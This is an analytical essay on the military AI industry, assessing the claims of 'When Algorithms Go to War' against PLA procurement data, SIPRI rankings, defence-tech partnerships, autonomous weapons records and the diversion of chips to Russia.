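China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes notices of some of the contracts it awards. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. They used language models to find the notices and extract the details, and checked a portion by hand. They then sorted the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that report no state ownership.

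Their data can be used to test the claim, made in the short chapter on China in *When algorithms go to war*, that most of the contracts went to traditional arms firms and institutes. Whether the claim is right depends on what one counts.

| Winners of two or more contracts | Contracts | Known value | Average, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | about 410 | USD 242.9 million | USD 747,340 |
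| Research institutions | 423 | USD 43.4 million | USD 161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 764 | USD 100.8 million | USD 170,048 |

(The number of contracts for state-owned companies is a calculation from the totals and averages that McFaul and colleagues give.)

The chapter is right when contracts are measured by value. State-owned companies alone won 63 per cent of the money, and the largest of them, the electronics group CETC, won 90 contracts. By number of contracts, private vendors are the largest group, with 48 per cent. State companies and research institutions together have 52 per cent, but this includes 224 contracts won by institutions outside the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the seven universities closest to the military. Many of these institutions are civilian universities rather than traditional military suppliers. Without those contracts, the traditional suppliers' share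 falls to about 38 per cent. McFaul and colleagues did not classify a further 1,200 or so organisations that won a single contract each. Since private firms predominate among the smaller winners, including these organisations would probably lower the traditional suppliers' share again.

PAX and Privacy International therefore wrote "most" too hastily, and the word obscures private vendors, the part of the Chinese market that resembles their own subject. The leading private vendor, iFlytek Digital, has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, which helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a decision-support system. Defense One (2025) describes private firms' sales, which range from geospatial intelligence to the TB-001, a large armed drone made by Tengden. It calls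 the drone sale one of the first known cases in which a company not owned by the state sold the PLA a complete weapon system.

China's policy of *military-civil fusion* has for years aimed to open military purchasing to civilian firms. An earlier CSET study concluded that the policy was helping the PLA buy commercial technology, including from abroad. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports on later Georgetown research, which lists subsidies and tax breaks among the incentives and describes Washington and Beijing as driving each other on. McFaul and colleagues, however, find it unclear whether the policy brought in the new suppliers.

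The 2,090 notices with a price add up to USD 535.5 million over two years, a surprisingly small sum that is less than half of Maven's ceiling. China must spend more than this on military AI, because the notices exclude everything secret and some months of 2023 are missing. Chinese prices are also lower, so the same money buys more. The comparison with Maven is inexact too, because Maven's figure is a ceiling and the Chinese total is made up of awards. It is also hard to tell which companies are private, because ownership in China is often obscure. For example, iFlytek sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but iFlytek executives turned out to be behind the new owners.

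The PLA published 1,039 AI-related notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues report this as a 16 per cent rise, but it is 20 per cent by their own figures. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations, and the great majority of the private vendors and research institutions among the repeat winners are not under American sanctions. Rules aimed at a few giant suppliers would cover much of the American market for military cloud services and software, but in China they would miss hundreds of small firms, most of them little known abroad.

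## Partnerships and investments linking technology companies and arms makers

The first key finding of "When Algorithms Go to War" describes the technology and arms sectors as "fusing". To show this, PAX and Privacy International need evidence of links between technology companies and arms makers as well as government contracts, which only show ties between a company and an army.

By one measure the two sectors were closer forty years ago, when several leading American technology companies owned arms businesses outright. Texas Instruments sold chips and pocket calculators, but it also made the HARM missile and the Paveway kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones. It sold its missile and bomb business to Raytheon, now part of RTX, in 1997. IBM had a division that built computers for submarines and military aircraft. It sold the division in 1994 to Loral, whose defence business Lockheed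 Martin bought two years later. Since then no technology giant has bought a prime defence contractor or been bought by one. Instead, the two sectors have become linked through sales, joint projects, minority shareholdings and job changes, which differ a good deal in how tightly they bind two companies.

### Sales from one to the other

Most of the links are ordinary purchases. Northrop Grumman, which builds the B-21 bomber, uses Nvidia servers for its AI work. In November 2022 Lockheed Martin became the first company outside government to run its own work inside Microsoft's cloud for secret material. Until then, contractors had to build and guard their own computer rooms to handle classified data. In March 2025 Lockheed Martin also agreed to add Google's generative AI to the system its engineers use to develop and test models.

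Technology companies sometimes supply arms makers without charge. In November 2024 Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, to use its Llama language models, which anyone could already download. Meta's licence had previously prohibited military use. Such an arrangement may matter more to an arms maker than a small order for cloud services.

Sales show that arms makers now rely on commercial computing, but little more, because banks, hospitals and car makers rely on the same few suppliers. Northrop Grumman's use of Nvidia servers would be evidence that the two industries are fusing if Nvidia had adapted the servers for weapons work, or if either company would struggle to replace the other. Lockheed Martin buys from both Microsoft and Google, which suggests it is trying to avoid depending on one supplier.

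### Joint products

Some technology companies and arms makers design products together, sharing plans, engineers and often the risk of failure. The best example is Meta's partnership with Anduril. In May 2025 they announced that they would build headsets and helmet displays for soldiers, with Meta contributing the display technology from its consumer goggles and Anduril the military software. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, sold his virtual-reality company, Oculus, to Facebook (now Meta) in 2014, and Facebook pushed him out three years later. The companies paid for the early work themselves. In September 2025 the US Army gave Anduril USD 159 million to develop prototypes, but it has not yet ordered the equipment in large numbers.

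Other announcements are harder to classify. In September 2025 Boeing's defence division and Palantir presented as a partnership an agreement under which Boeing would use Palantir's software to combine data from more than a dozen factories, and Palantir would help with classified projects that neither company named. The software arrangement is a sale, but outsiders can't tell whether the classified work is joint development. BAE Systems has an agreement with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and builds AI applications, to put more AI into military equipment. RTX's Raytheon division is working with Amazon's cloud business on processing satellite data.

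Almost everything known about these projects comes from the companies' own press releases. These are reliable evidence that two companies signed something and want investors and officials to know about it, but poor evidence of a working product. Terms like "strategic partnership" have no fixed meaning and can cover a joint laboratory or a discount on software licences, and companies seldom announce when a partnership lapses. Microsoft's headset had a signed production contract and years of Army money behind it, yet soldiers who tested early versions reported headaches and nausea. Press releases can also understate the extent of military work, since companies cannot advertise secret projects.

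SIPRI, which ranks the world's hundred largest arms companies each year, provides independent support for the general trend. Its *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) names BAE Systems and RTX among the major producers that took steps in 2025 to integrate more AI into their products and services. Public evidence shows little more than that such steps were taken.

### Shares

Ownership would be the most convincing evidence that technology companies and arms makers are fusing, but there is little of it. PAX and Privacy International rely on Meta's purchase of 49 per cent of Scale AI for USD 14.3 billion in June 2025. Scale does substantial work for the Pentagon, including software for planning military operations, and the purchase indirectly links Meta to BAE Systems. But Meta's shares carry no votes, so Meta can profit from growth in Scale's military business but cannot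 use the shares to decide what Scale builds. The deal's main attraction seems to have been Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, who left to run Meta's AI work.

SpaceX is a better example. Google and the investment firm Fidelity bought about a tenth of the company for USD 1 billion in 2015, long before it had much military business. In February 2026 SpaceX took over xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, literally fusing a builder of spy satellites with a developer of large language models.

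The selection of companies in "When Algorithms Go to War" excludes a European case. In September 2023 the Swedish aircraft maker Saab paid EUR 75 million for 5 per cent of Helsing, the German military AI company, and the two have since worked together on software for Saab's Gripen fighter. The deal gave an established arms maker a stake in an AI company, though Helsing has never had a civilian business to combine with military work.

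Such links can also end. In December 2013 Google bought Boston Dynamics, whose walking robots the Pentagon had helped to finance. Google honoured the existing military contracts but said it did not intend to become a military contractor, and it sold the company in 2017.

### People

In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. They kept their jobs and were to advise the Army part-time. The Army said it would keep them away from decisions that could benefit their employers. This restriction is easier to enforce for a particular contract than for general advice, because an officer who recommends buying more commercial software helps every company that sells it.

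Other people have left industry for government, or the reverse. Michael Obadal, formerly of Anduril, became under secretary of the Army, its second-highest civilian job, in September 2025. Cameron Stanley, whose Pentagon office oversees the Maven Smart System, came from Amazon's cloud business. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, left Congress in 2024 and took charge of Palantir's defence business.

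Arms makers have hired former officials for generations. The US Government Accountability Office found that the fourteen largest defence contractors employed 1,718 former senior and purchasing officials from the Pentagon in 2019. A few dozen technology executives is a small number by comparison, but it does suggest that technology companies now recruit and lobby as defence contractors do. This supports the idea of a military-industrial complex in Eisenhower's sense better than the idea that the two industries are becoming one.

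### What separates a neo-prime from a prime

The two industries overlap most in the neo-primes, which differ from the older primes first in who pays for development. An older prime usually waits for the Pentagon to write a specification, then develops the weapon at government expense. Under a *cost-plus* contract, the government refunds the contractor's costs and adds a fee. If an aircraft is expected to cost USD 10 billion to develop, with an agreed fee of USD 800 million, and the cost rises to USD 15 billion, the government normally pays the extra USD 5 billion too. The contractor's fee may stay at USD 800 million, but the contractor doesn't bear the loss, so it has only a weak reason to keep costs down.

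A neo-prime raises money from investors and builds a product it thinks an army will want before offering it at a fixed price. Anduril raised USD 2.5 billion in June 2025 at a valuation of USD 30.5 billion, and according to press reports early in 2026, it was seeking about twice that valuation. The investors lose money if development costs too much, but if it goes well, the company may keep a larger profit than a cost-plus contract would allow, and the customer cannot as easily see what the product cost to make.

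Lockheed Martin sells a limited number of very expensive aircraft and earns money maintaining them for decades. Anduril sells cheaper drones, towers and interceptors, which it hopes to make in large numbers, and connects them through one program, Lattice. Palantir sells access to software, mostly by subscription. Copying software costs almost nothing, and Palantir's operating profit in 2025 was about 32% of sales, compared with about 10% at Lockheed Martin.

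In practice the two business models overlap. Primes also take fixed-price contracts, which sometimes lead to large losses. Boeing, for example, has lost more than USD 7 billion on a tanker aircraft that it agreed to develop for the Air Force on such terms. Neo-primes also accept government money for development, as Anduril did for the Army's headset. The label describes a company's origins and how it prefers to work, and Anduril will look more like a prime as it supplies more weapons that the forces have to maintain for thirty years.

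### From rivals to partners

Palantir and Anduril both built their reputations by attacking the large, established defence contractors. Palantir sued the Army in 2016 because the Army planned to have contractors develop a new intelligence system without properly considering products already on sale. A federal judge agreed, and in 2019 Palantir beat Raytheon to a contract for part of the system. In 2022 Anduril argued in a manifesto, *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, that the large contractors had neither the software engineers nor the incentives to build what the military would need in the next war. Palantir's Shyam Sankar made a similar case against cost-plus contracts in a 2024 essay.

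By then they were already working with the companies they criticised. In March 2024 Palantir, again competing with RTX, won a USD 178 million contract for TITAN, a truck-mounted station that collects data from satellites and other sensors to help find targets for long-range missiles. Its subcontractors included Anduril and two large arms producers, Northrop Grumman and L3Harris. A software company was therefore directing the work of established contractors, the reverse of the usual order. Anduril bought a maker of rocket motors in 2023 and has tested a rocket motor with Raytheon.

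Software companies and prime contractors both have strong practical reasons to work together. The primes built the aircraft, ships and missiles that the armed forces will use for decades, and they hold the technical data needed to connect anything to them. A software company that refuses to work with them limits itself to new equipment. The primes would need years to build software teams of the same quality, and would have to pay higher salaries than they usually do. Army buyers also often want one company to be responsible for a whole system, so companies that compete for one contract bid together for the next.

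These alliances are good evidence for PAX and Privacy International's argument. But they link the prime contractors to two companies that wanted military work from the start, and of the two, only Palantir has a large civilian business. Sales between the prime contractors and the consumer technology giants are still far more common than joint development.

### Market value and arms revenue

On the stock market, the newcomers can already look bigger than the companies they challenge. The values below are approximate.

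| Company | Market value, end of 2025 | Total sales, 2025 | Market value per dollar of sales | Arms revenue, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | USD 425 billion | USD 4.5 billion | USD 94 | USD 1.6 billion at most |
| RTX | USD 245 billion | USD 89 billion | USD 2.80 | USD 43.6 billion |
| Lockheed Martin | USD 112 billion | USD 75 billion | USD 1.50 | USD 64.7 billion |

Investors valued Palantir at more than RTX and Lockheed Martin combined, although its sales were less than 3 per cent of their combined sales. Market value does not show how much of a country's military equipment a company supplies. It reflects the profits that buyers expect the company to make in future, and it can fall by half in a few months without any change in what the company makes. Palantir's market value also covers its civilian business, which grew faster than its government work in 2025. A high share price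 still gives a company power, because it can use its shares to buy other companies and attract engineers.

*The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Lopes da Silva, 2026) reports that the hundred largest arms companies earned a record USD 766 billion from arms and military services in 2025, up 7.7 per cent from the year before after inflation. The ten largest took 47 per cent of the total. Anduril and Palantir entered SIPRI's ranking for the first time and had the fastest growth, at 115 and 67 per cent. SpaceX had entered a year earlier. Its arms revenue more than doubled in 2024, to USD 1.8 billion, according to *U.S. arms producers take nearly half of global Top 100 revenues* (2025), from Cambodia's state news agency, AKP.

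Both are still small, though. Anduril's sales were about USD 1 billion in 2024. For Palantir, Defense News' *Drones, AI and robotics challenge order of Top 100 defense firms* (2025) puts defence revenue in that year at nearly USD 1.6 billion. Applying SIPRI's growth rates to these amounts gives:

Anduril: 1.0 × 2.15 = USD 2.2 billion

Palantir: 1.6 × 1.67 = USD 2.7 billion

The combined total is USD 4.9 billion, or about 0.6 per cent of the hundred companies' revenue. Lockheed Martin's revenue alone was thirteen times that total in 2024.

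The same rough figures look more impressive as a share of growth. The 38 American companies in the ranking increased their arms revenue by 3.6 per cent, or about USD 12 billion, to USD 352 billion. Anduril and Palantir would account for some USD 2.2 billion of that increase, more than a sixth. In the United States, the newcomers therefore already matter when buyers decide how to spend additional money.

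European companies contributed most to the worldwide increase, with growth of 13 per cent that had little to do with Silicon Valley. SIPRI attributes the demand to the war in Ukraine and rising military budgets. The American share of the total fell from 49 to 46 per cent. European companies are also moving from civilian to military work, but much of this shift is in factories. The German company Rheinmetall, which used to make car parts as well as tanks and ammunition, earned all of its 2025 revenue from arms after selling its civilian businesses or converting them to arms production. At Diehl, another German company, the share of revenue from arms has almost tripled in a decade. Nan Tian, who directs SIPRI's work on the arms industry, says that strong demand and new technologies such as AI are "drawing more primarily civilian companies and production capacity into the defence sector". This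 supports PAX and Privacy International's view that civilian companies are moving into military work, though Tian presents AI as only part of the cause.

Defense News ranked Palantir 70th and Anduril 93rd for 2024, but neither appeared in SIPRI's list for that year, probably because the two rankings count different revenue. The USD 1.6 billion that Defense News lists for Palantir is close to the company's income from all governments that year, including health and immigration agencies. SIPRI (2025) counts only military goods and services sold to military customers, so the calculation above gives an upper limit for Palantir. Rankings can also hide growth, because a growing company may still fall when others grow faster. Kratos, an American drone maker, increased its defence revenue by 38 per cent in 2024 but slipped from 89th to 91st.

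SIPRI's definition excludes general-purpose goods, such as office computers, even when an army buys them. Cloud storage is hard to classify under that rule, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft appeared in SIPRI's list of a hundred companies for 2024. The best available measure of the arms industry therefore depends on a distinction between civilian and military products that PAX and Privacy International believe is disappearing. If they are right, the ranking will understate how far the technology and arms industries have fused.

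### Wealth, access and influence

PAX and Privacy International also argue that a few immensely rich company owners now have dangerous power over security policy. They support this with a table of the owners' personal fortunes and an account of their ties to the US government.

A table of voting rights would be more useful than a table of wealth for showing who can decide that a company will supply a war, because wealth is a poor measure of control. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta but has about 60 per cent of the votes, because his shares carry extra voting rights. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a narrow majority of the votes at Alphabet. Palantir's founders have a special class of shares that gives them almost half the votes even if they sell most of their stock. Jensen Huang is also one of the world's richest people, but he owns less than 4 per cent of Nvidia and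 its other shareholders could outvote him.

The political ties are easy to document. Musk spent about USD 290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Trump, and then led the government's cost-cutting drive until the end of May 2025 while SpaceX held billions of dollars in federal contracts. Peter Thiel, a Palantir founder, gave USD 15 million to support J. D. Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, and his investment firm was an early backer of Anduril. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each gave USD 1 million to Trump's inauguration. These ties establish access, but showing influence would also require evidence that a decision would have gone differently without the company's efforts.

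A few episodes come close to such a test. Huang lobbied Trump in person against limits on chip sales to China, and in 2025 the government allowed Nvidia to resume sales there in return for a share of the revenue. That looks like influence, though it was over trade policy and Nvidia had to pay for it. In April 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer commercial products where it could, as Palantir had demanded in court in 2016. But Congress had already written that preference into law in 1994, and reformers in both parties had long wanted the Pentagon to take it seriously, so Trump might well have issued the order without Palantir.

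After Musk and Trump fell out in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts, and officials reviewed them. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, they concluded that most were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to give up. SpaceX had lost its friend in the White House but kept its position because the government had no replacement for its rockets. This suggests that the concentration of technical capacity deserves more attention than the owners' wealth or friendships, which can change within a week.

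The Brennan Center also says the large AI suppliers' influence on policymaking is growing. It attributes the concentration of spending partly to how few companies can afford to develop and support these systems. If that is the main cause, stricter rules on donations and job changes would not solve most of the problem.

### Do the newcomers increase competition?

Defenders of the neo-primes reply that power was already concentrated and that new companies are the solution. The Pentagon made the first point itself in 2022, when it reported that mergers since the 1990s had reduced the number of large aerospace and defence contractors from 51 to five, and the number of tactical missile suppliers from thirteen to three. A government with three suppliers has little choice when one is late or raises its price. On this view, Anduril and Palantir make the arms market more open, and their partnerships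 with the primes are how newcomers enter it.

SpaceX broke a near-monopoly on American military rocket launches and then became the dominant supplier itself. From 2006, United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, launched nearly all large American military satellites. SpaceX sued for the right to compete, and the Air Force approved its rocket in 2015. The next year SpaceX won its first such launch for USD 83 million, about 40 per cent less than the Air Force had usually paid, and United Launch Alliance had to develop a cheaper rocket. When the Space Force divided 54 future launches among three companies in April 2025, SpaceX got 28, United Launch Alliance 19 and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin 7.

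Three bidders are better for the government than one, and PAX and Privacy International give this benefit too little weight. But their objection concerns who controls the infrastructure of war, which a lower price does not address, and two of the three bidders belong to men whose fortunes come largely from technology companies. Software may also be harder to open to competition than launches, because an army can move a satellite to another rocket more easily than it can move its data and procedures to another company's program.

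## Autonomous weapons, recovered components and attacks on data centres

In their third finding, PAX and Privacy International describe increasingly autonomous weapons as "proliferating and being battle-tested". Anduril and the established arms makers all advertise weapons that need less human help than before. How well the evidence supports the finding depends on which tasks the software performs and whether the evidence comes from advertising, test flights or combat.

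### What a weapon can do by itself

Software can take over at least four tasks in a strike: navigating to the area, recognising an object as a possible target, choosing it over other objects, and committing to the attack. Navigation is the least disputed. Cruise missiles have flown themselves to fixed coordinates for decades, and where an enemy jams satellite signals, a drone can find its way by comparing the ground below with stored images. To recognise a possible target, the weapon compares its radar or camera data with patterns of known objects, such as the shape of a tank. Recognition mistakes can be serious, but a person who sees the result before choosing a target may still catch them.

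The dispute over autonomous weapons is mainly about whether a person or a machine chooses the target and commits to the attack. Under the Pentagon's directive, a missile that homes in on a target someone has picked is only "semi-autonomous". This distinction can be unclear because a person can define a target narrowly or broadly. An officer might send a missile against one particular tank, or against any tank it finds within a square kilometre, and the hardware may be the same for both. Outsiders who examine the weapon can't easily tell which kind of order its software accepts, and an update can change this.

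Highly autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Since 1980 the US Navy has used the Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a separate order for each. Israel's Harpy selects its target from the radars it detects. Both weapons' targets are fairly easy to recognise, since few civilian objects fly towards a warship at the speed of sound or transmit like an air-defence radar. Telling an army truck from a farmer's, or a soldier from a civilian, is much harder.

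### Six examples

The Brimstone missile is the oldest weapon among the examples in "When Algorithms Go to War" and one of the most autonomous. PAX and Privacy International list it under BAE Systems, which owns 37.5 per cent of its manufacturer, MBDA. British planners wanted it to attack columns of Soviet tanks. In its original radar mode, the aircrew gives the missile an area to search. It compares radar echoes from the ground with stored patterns of armoured vehicles and attacks a match, without the crew having picked that vehicle. In Afghanistan, British rules required a person to identify each target, so the Royal Air Force deliberately reduced the missile's autonomy by buying a version that can also follow a laser beam pointed by an operator. In September 2011, long before the current boom in AI, British jets fired a salvo in radar mode at an armoured column near Sebha in Libya and destroyed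 seven or eight vehicles.

RTX's StormBreaker is a glide bomb that can hit a moving vehicle more than 70 kilometres away. The aircrew assigns the target, and as the bomb approaches, it combines radar, infrared and laser sensors to find the vehicle through rain or smoke. RTX also advertises that the bomb can classify targets by itself. The US Air Force tested StormBreaker extensively before approving it for the F-15E fighter in 2020, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from RTX's marketing. The best-known problem in those years was mechanical. Production stopped in 2019 because clips that held the folding fins in place could fail.

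Northrop Grumman's Lumberjack, introduced in 2025, is a small jet-powered attack drone meant to be cheap enough to lose. All public evidence about it comes from the company's own descriptions and demonstrations. According to the company, the drone can carry different equipment, from a warhead to a jammer, so its autonomy will depend on what a customer installs.

Lockheed Martin's Project Overwatch is software meant to help F-35 pilots quickly work out which of the radar and radio signals picked up by the aircraft's sensors come from enemy air-defence batteries. In a test flight from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, which the company announced early in 2026, an AI model identified the sources of such signals, and the results appeared on the pilot's display. Engineers also retrained the model with new signals between flights. Overwatch is a decision-support system because it identifies possible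 targets but the pilot decides how to respond. Lockheed Martin has not published an error rate, so it is unclear how often the model's identifications were correct.

Troops launch Anduril's Altius drone from a tube on the ground, on a vehicle or on an aircraft. The attack version circles, sends back video and dives at a target its operator selects. Fury, the company's much larger uncrewed fighter, is one of the Air Force's *collaborative combat aircraft*, jet drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and carry sensors or missiles. It first flew in October 2025. Anduril says it flew its planned route by itself while an operator supervised. The Air Force says people will decide whether to use Fury's weapons.

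| System | What the software does | Who picks the target | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone | Searches for vehicles and homes in on one | The crew picks an area or, with the laser, a single target | Combat |
| StormBreaker | Finds and follows a moving vehicle in bad weather | The aircrew | Government tests |
| Lumberjack | Flies to the area; the rest depends on its equipment | Depends on its equipment | Maker's descriptions and demonstrations |
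| Project Overwatch | Identifies sources of radar and radio signals | The pilot | A test reported by the maker |
| Altius | Flies, circles and dives at the target | The operator | Combat, with poor reported results |
| Fury | Flies and manoeuvres | A person, according to the Air Force | Test flights |

Of these six, only Brimstone and Altius have a combat record that provides much evidence of how well their autonomy works, and Brimstone's design is decades old. Better evidence for the finding comes from outside the seventeen companies. Many Ukrainian and Russian drones now have *terminal guidance*, which means the operator picks a target on the video feed and the drone follows it without help for the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. In July 2025 Auterion, a drone-software company, announced that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon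 contract. This is clearly proliferation, though a person still chooses the target.

### When the weapons failed

Anduril told CBS in 2025 that its Altius drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars in Ukraine. That November, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some of the drones had crashed or missed their targets, and that soldiers of Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had found them so unreliable that they stopped using them in 2024. Anduril's Ghost, a small reconnaissance helicopter, had earlier struggled with Russian jamming.

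The *Journal* also described failures in the United States. During a Navy exercise off California in May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software stopped responding properly, and sailors warned that such failures could lead to deaths. A mechanical fault damaged Fury's engine in a ground test. Reuters reported that two Altius drones crashed during Air Force trials in Florida.

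Anduril replied that it tests its products hard, expects many of them to fail and fixes the problems it finds. It accused the *Journal* of building a story out of a few setbacks. This defence is reasonable for the engine and the Florida crashes, since a company that never breaks a prototype is probably testing too gently, but it doesn't apply to Ukraine, where soldiers were using a finished product in a war. Anduril's claim of successful strikes and the SBU's reported verdict could both be true if the drones worked early on and failed as Russian jamming improved. Neither side has published the number of launches and hits, which would settle the disagreement.

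These failures weaken any claim that American start-ups already sell reliable autonomous weapons. The weapons are still dangerous, because a drone that loses its way can explode among civilians. Jamming also gives manufacturers a reason to automate further, because jamming a radio link doesn't stop a drone that can choose and attack a target without one.

### Drone wingmen and a USD 54.6 billion request

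PAX and Privacy International finished their research while Anduril and General Atomics, an older drone maker, were still waiting for the Air Force to decide on production of its uncrewed fighters. The Air Force chose both companies in June 2026, Novelly (2026) reported in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*. Their aircraft are the first collaborative combat aircraft that the Air Force has cleared for production, according to Scanlon (2026) in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*. Anduril says in The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen* that its production line can already deliver up to 150 aircraft a year, though the Air Force may order far fewer.

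The Air Force buys the software that will fly the missions separately from the aircraft. *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) describes contracts for the aircraft and for "mission autonomy software" as parts of the same first stage. The number of software companies still competing is unclear. Novelly counts six besides the two aircraft makers, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* refers to three other firms. Buying the software separately gives the Air Force more choice of suppliers. It also means that the same aircraft could become considerably more autonomous through a software change, without a new aircraft contract to alert the public.

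PAX and Privacy International also cite the Pentagon's USD 54.6 billion request for autonomous warfare in the 2027 budget year. The Pentagon office in charge, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, had about USD 225 million the year before, so the request was some 240 times as large. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down a USD 53.6 billion request for the same year under the heading "Drone Dominance". The two totals are so close that they probably cover mostly the same money.

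| Purpose | Request for 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | USD 16.9 billion | 32% |
| Defence against drones | USD 14.4 billion | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | USD 13.5 billion | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | USD 4.5 billion | 8% |
| Institutions and personnel | USD 4.3 billion | 8% |

More than a quarter of the money would go to defence against drones, and another quarter to logistics. The largest item includes aircraft and boats that people steer by remote control. The total is good evidence of how seriously the Pentagon now takes drones, but it is much more than the United States plans to spend on weapons that choose their own targets.

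The Pentagon also did not have the money yet when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, asked in October 2026 for roughly USD 50 billion through *reconciliation*, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Oliverio notes that the budget documents do not show whether this is the same money as the USD 53.6 billion, so adding the two could count most of it twice. Hegseth said that the forces would have hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones in 2026 and millions in later years. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June the Pentagon had been prepared to consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone spending if Congress refused a larger package of USD 350 billion.

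On 30 September Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to start work on 1 October 2027 under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon still needs legislation for it. The idea has support in Congress. Novelly (2026) reported in June, in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, that the Senate's armed services committee had put a similar command into its version of the annual defence bill. Money is a bigger obstacle. Myers (2026) explained in late October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, that the start-up funds depend on a reconciliation bill that may not pass.

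In the same speech, Hegseth named Elon Musk and Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, as co-directors of Project Meridian, a study of future warfare and the technology it will require, some of which their companies sell. The appointments came too late for the report, but they illustrate its first finding better than many of the partnerships between companies do.

### American chips in Russian weapons

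Investigators can examine weapons wreckage directly, without relying on a company's description. Ukrainian investigators have found an older model of Nvidia's Jetson computer in the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, and newer Orin models in a version of Russia's Shahed attack drone and in a smaller Russian drone, the V2U. A Jetson is about the size of a bank card and runs AI models on a robot or camera without an internet connection. Students and hobbyists use them, and the cheapest Orin kit cost USD 249 in 2025.

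Ukraine's military intelligence says that the V2U, a Russian drone, can use AI to search for and select targets. If so, it is closer to full autonomy than most of the American weapons in the profiles. Its onboard computer is powerful enough to run such software, but the computer's presence doesn't show how often operators let the drone select its own targets.

The AMD parts are mostly programmable chips that engineers configure for tasks such as signal processing. They have turned up in drones and in the Kh-101 cruise missile. Many carry the name of Xilinx, which AMD bought in February 2022, a few days before the full-scale invasion. Some of the recovered chips therefore left the factory before AMD owned Xilinx and before the United States banned most chip exports to Russia.

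Usually, a manufacturer legally sells a large batch to an authorised distributor, who sells part of it to an electronics firm or a smaller trader. A later buyer, often in Hong Kong, mainland China, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, resells the parts to an importer in Russia. Each trader can truthfully say that the buyer was not a Russian arms factory. Small, cheap parts are also easy to post or carry across a border in a suitcase.

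The markings on a chip usually identify its manufacturer, model and production batch, and often the week of production. The manufacturer can look up which distributor received the batch. If the chip was made after the export ban, its presence in a Russian missile proves that someone diverted it from legal trade. An older chip proves less, since a Russian company may have bought it lawfully before the ban. Neither proves that Nvidia or AMD sold anything to Russia's armed forces, because the markings do not show later sales. To trace those, investigators need invoices and customs records, or the cooperation of each trader. They also have to allow for counterfeits and chips taken from used equipment.

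Nvidia says it does not sell to Russia and cuts off customers that break export rules. AMD stopped its sales there in 2022 and says it follows the rules. These statements can be true even though chips still reach Russia, so the dispute is about how hard the companies try to stop diversion once they know about it. In September 2024 a US Senate subcommittee criticised four chip makers, including AMD, for weak checks on their distributors. A manufacturer cannot track every cheap part, but it can audit distributors whose batches keep turning up in missiles and stop supplying those that have no good explanation.

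Ukrainian civilians took this argument to court in Texas in December 2025. Their lawsuits accuse AMD, Intel, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics of negligence over five Russian attacks between 2023 and 2025. The plaintiffs claim that the companies knew traders were diverting chips and ignored it. Nvidia is not a defendant. Intel replied that it does no business in Russia and complies with export laws.

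The claimants have to connect a company's carelessness to the weapon that injured them or killed their relatives. They need evidence that the missile in question contained an AMD chip, not just that Russian missiles in general do. They also have to show that better checks would have stopped that chip and that Russia could not have used another part. The companies can argue that the deliberate acts of smugglers and the Russian military relieve them of responsibility. In a 2023 case about Islamic State's use of Twitter, the US Supreme Court refused to hold a company liable for an attack merely because the attackers had used a service open to everyone. That case arose under an anti-terrorism law, so it does not decide a negligence claim in Texas, but it shows how reluctant American courts are to hold a supplier responsible for a distant customer's crime. The lawsuits may be useful even if they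 fail, because a judge can order the companies to hand over internal records about their distributors.

### Starlink on both sides of the front

Unlike a chip maker, SpaceX can switch off a product after selling it. Ukrainian soldiers use its Starlink terminals to send drone video to headquarters and pass coordinates to artillery, and some of Ukraine's explosive boats have depended on them for steering.

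This gave a private company influence over military operations. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet, saying he did not want SpaceX to take part in a major act of war. Reuters later reported that he had also ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian offensive around Kherson that month, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate. A company can also disrupt an army's communications by accident. In July 2025 a software fault shut down Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours, and a Ukrainian commander said it had gone down along the whole front.

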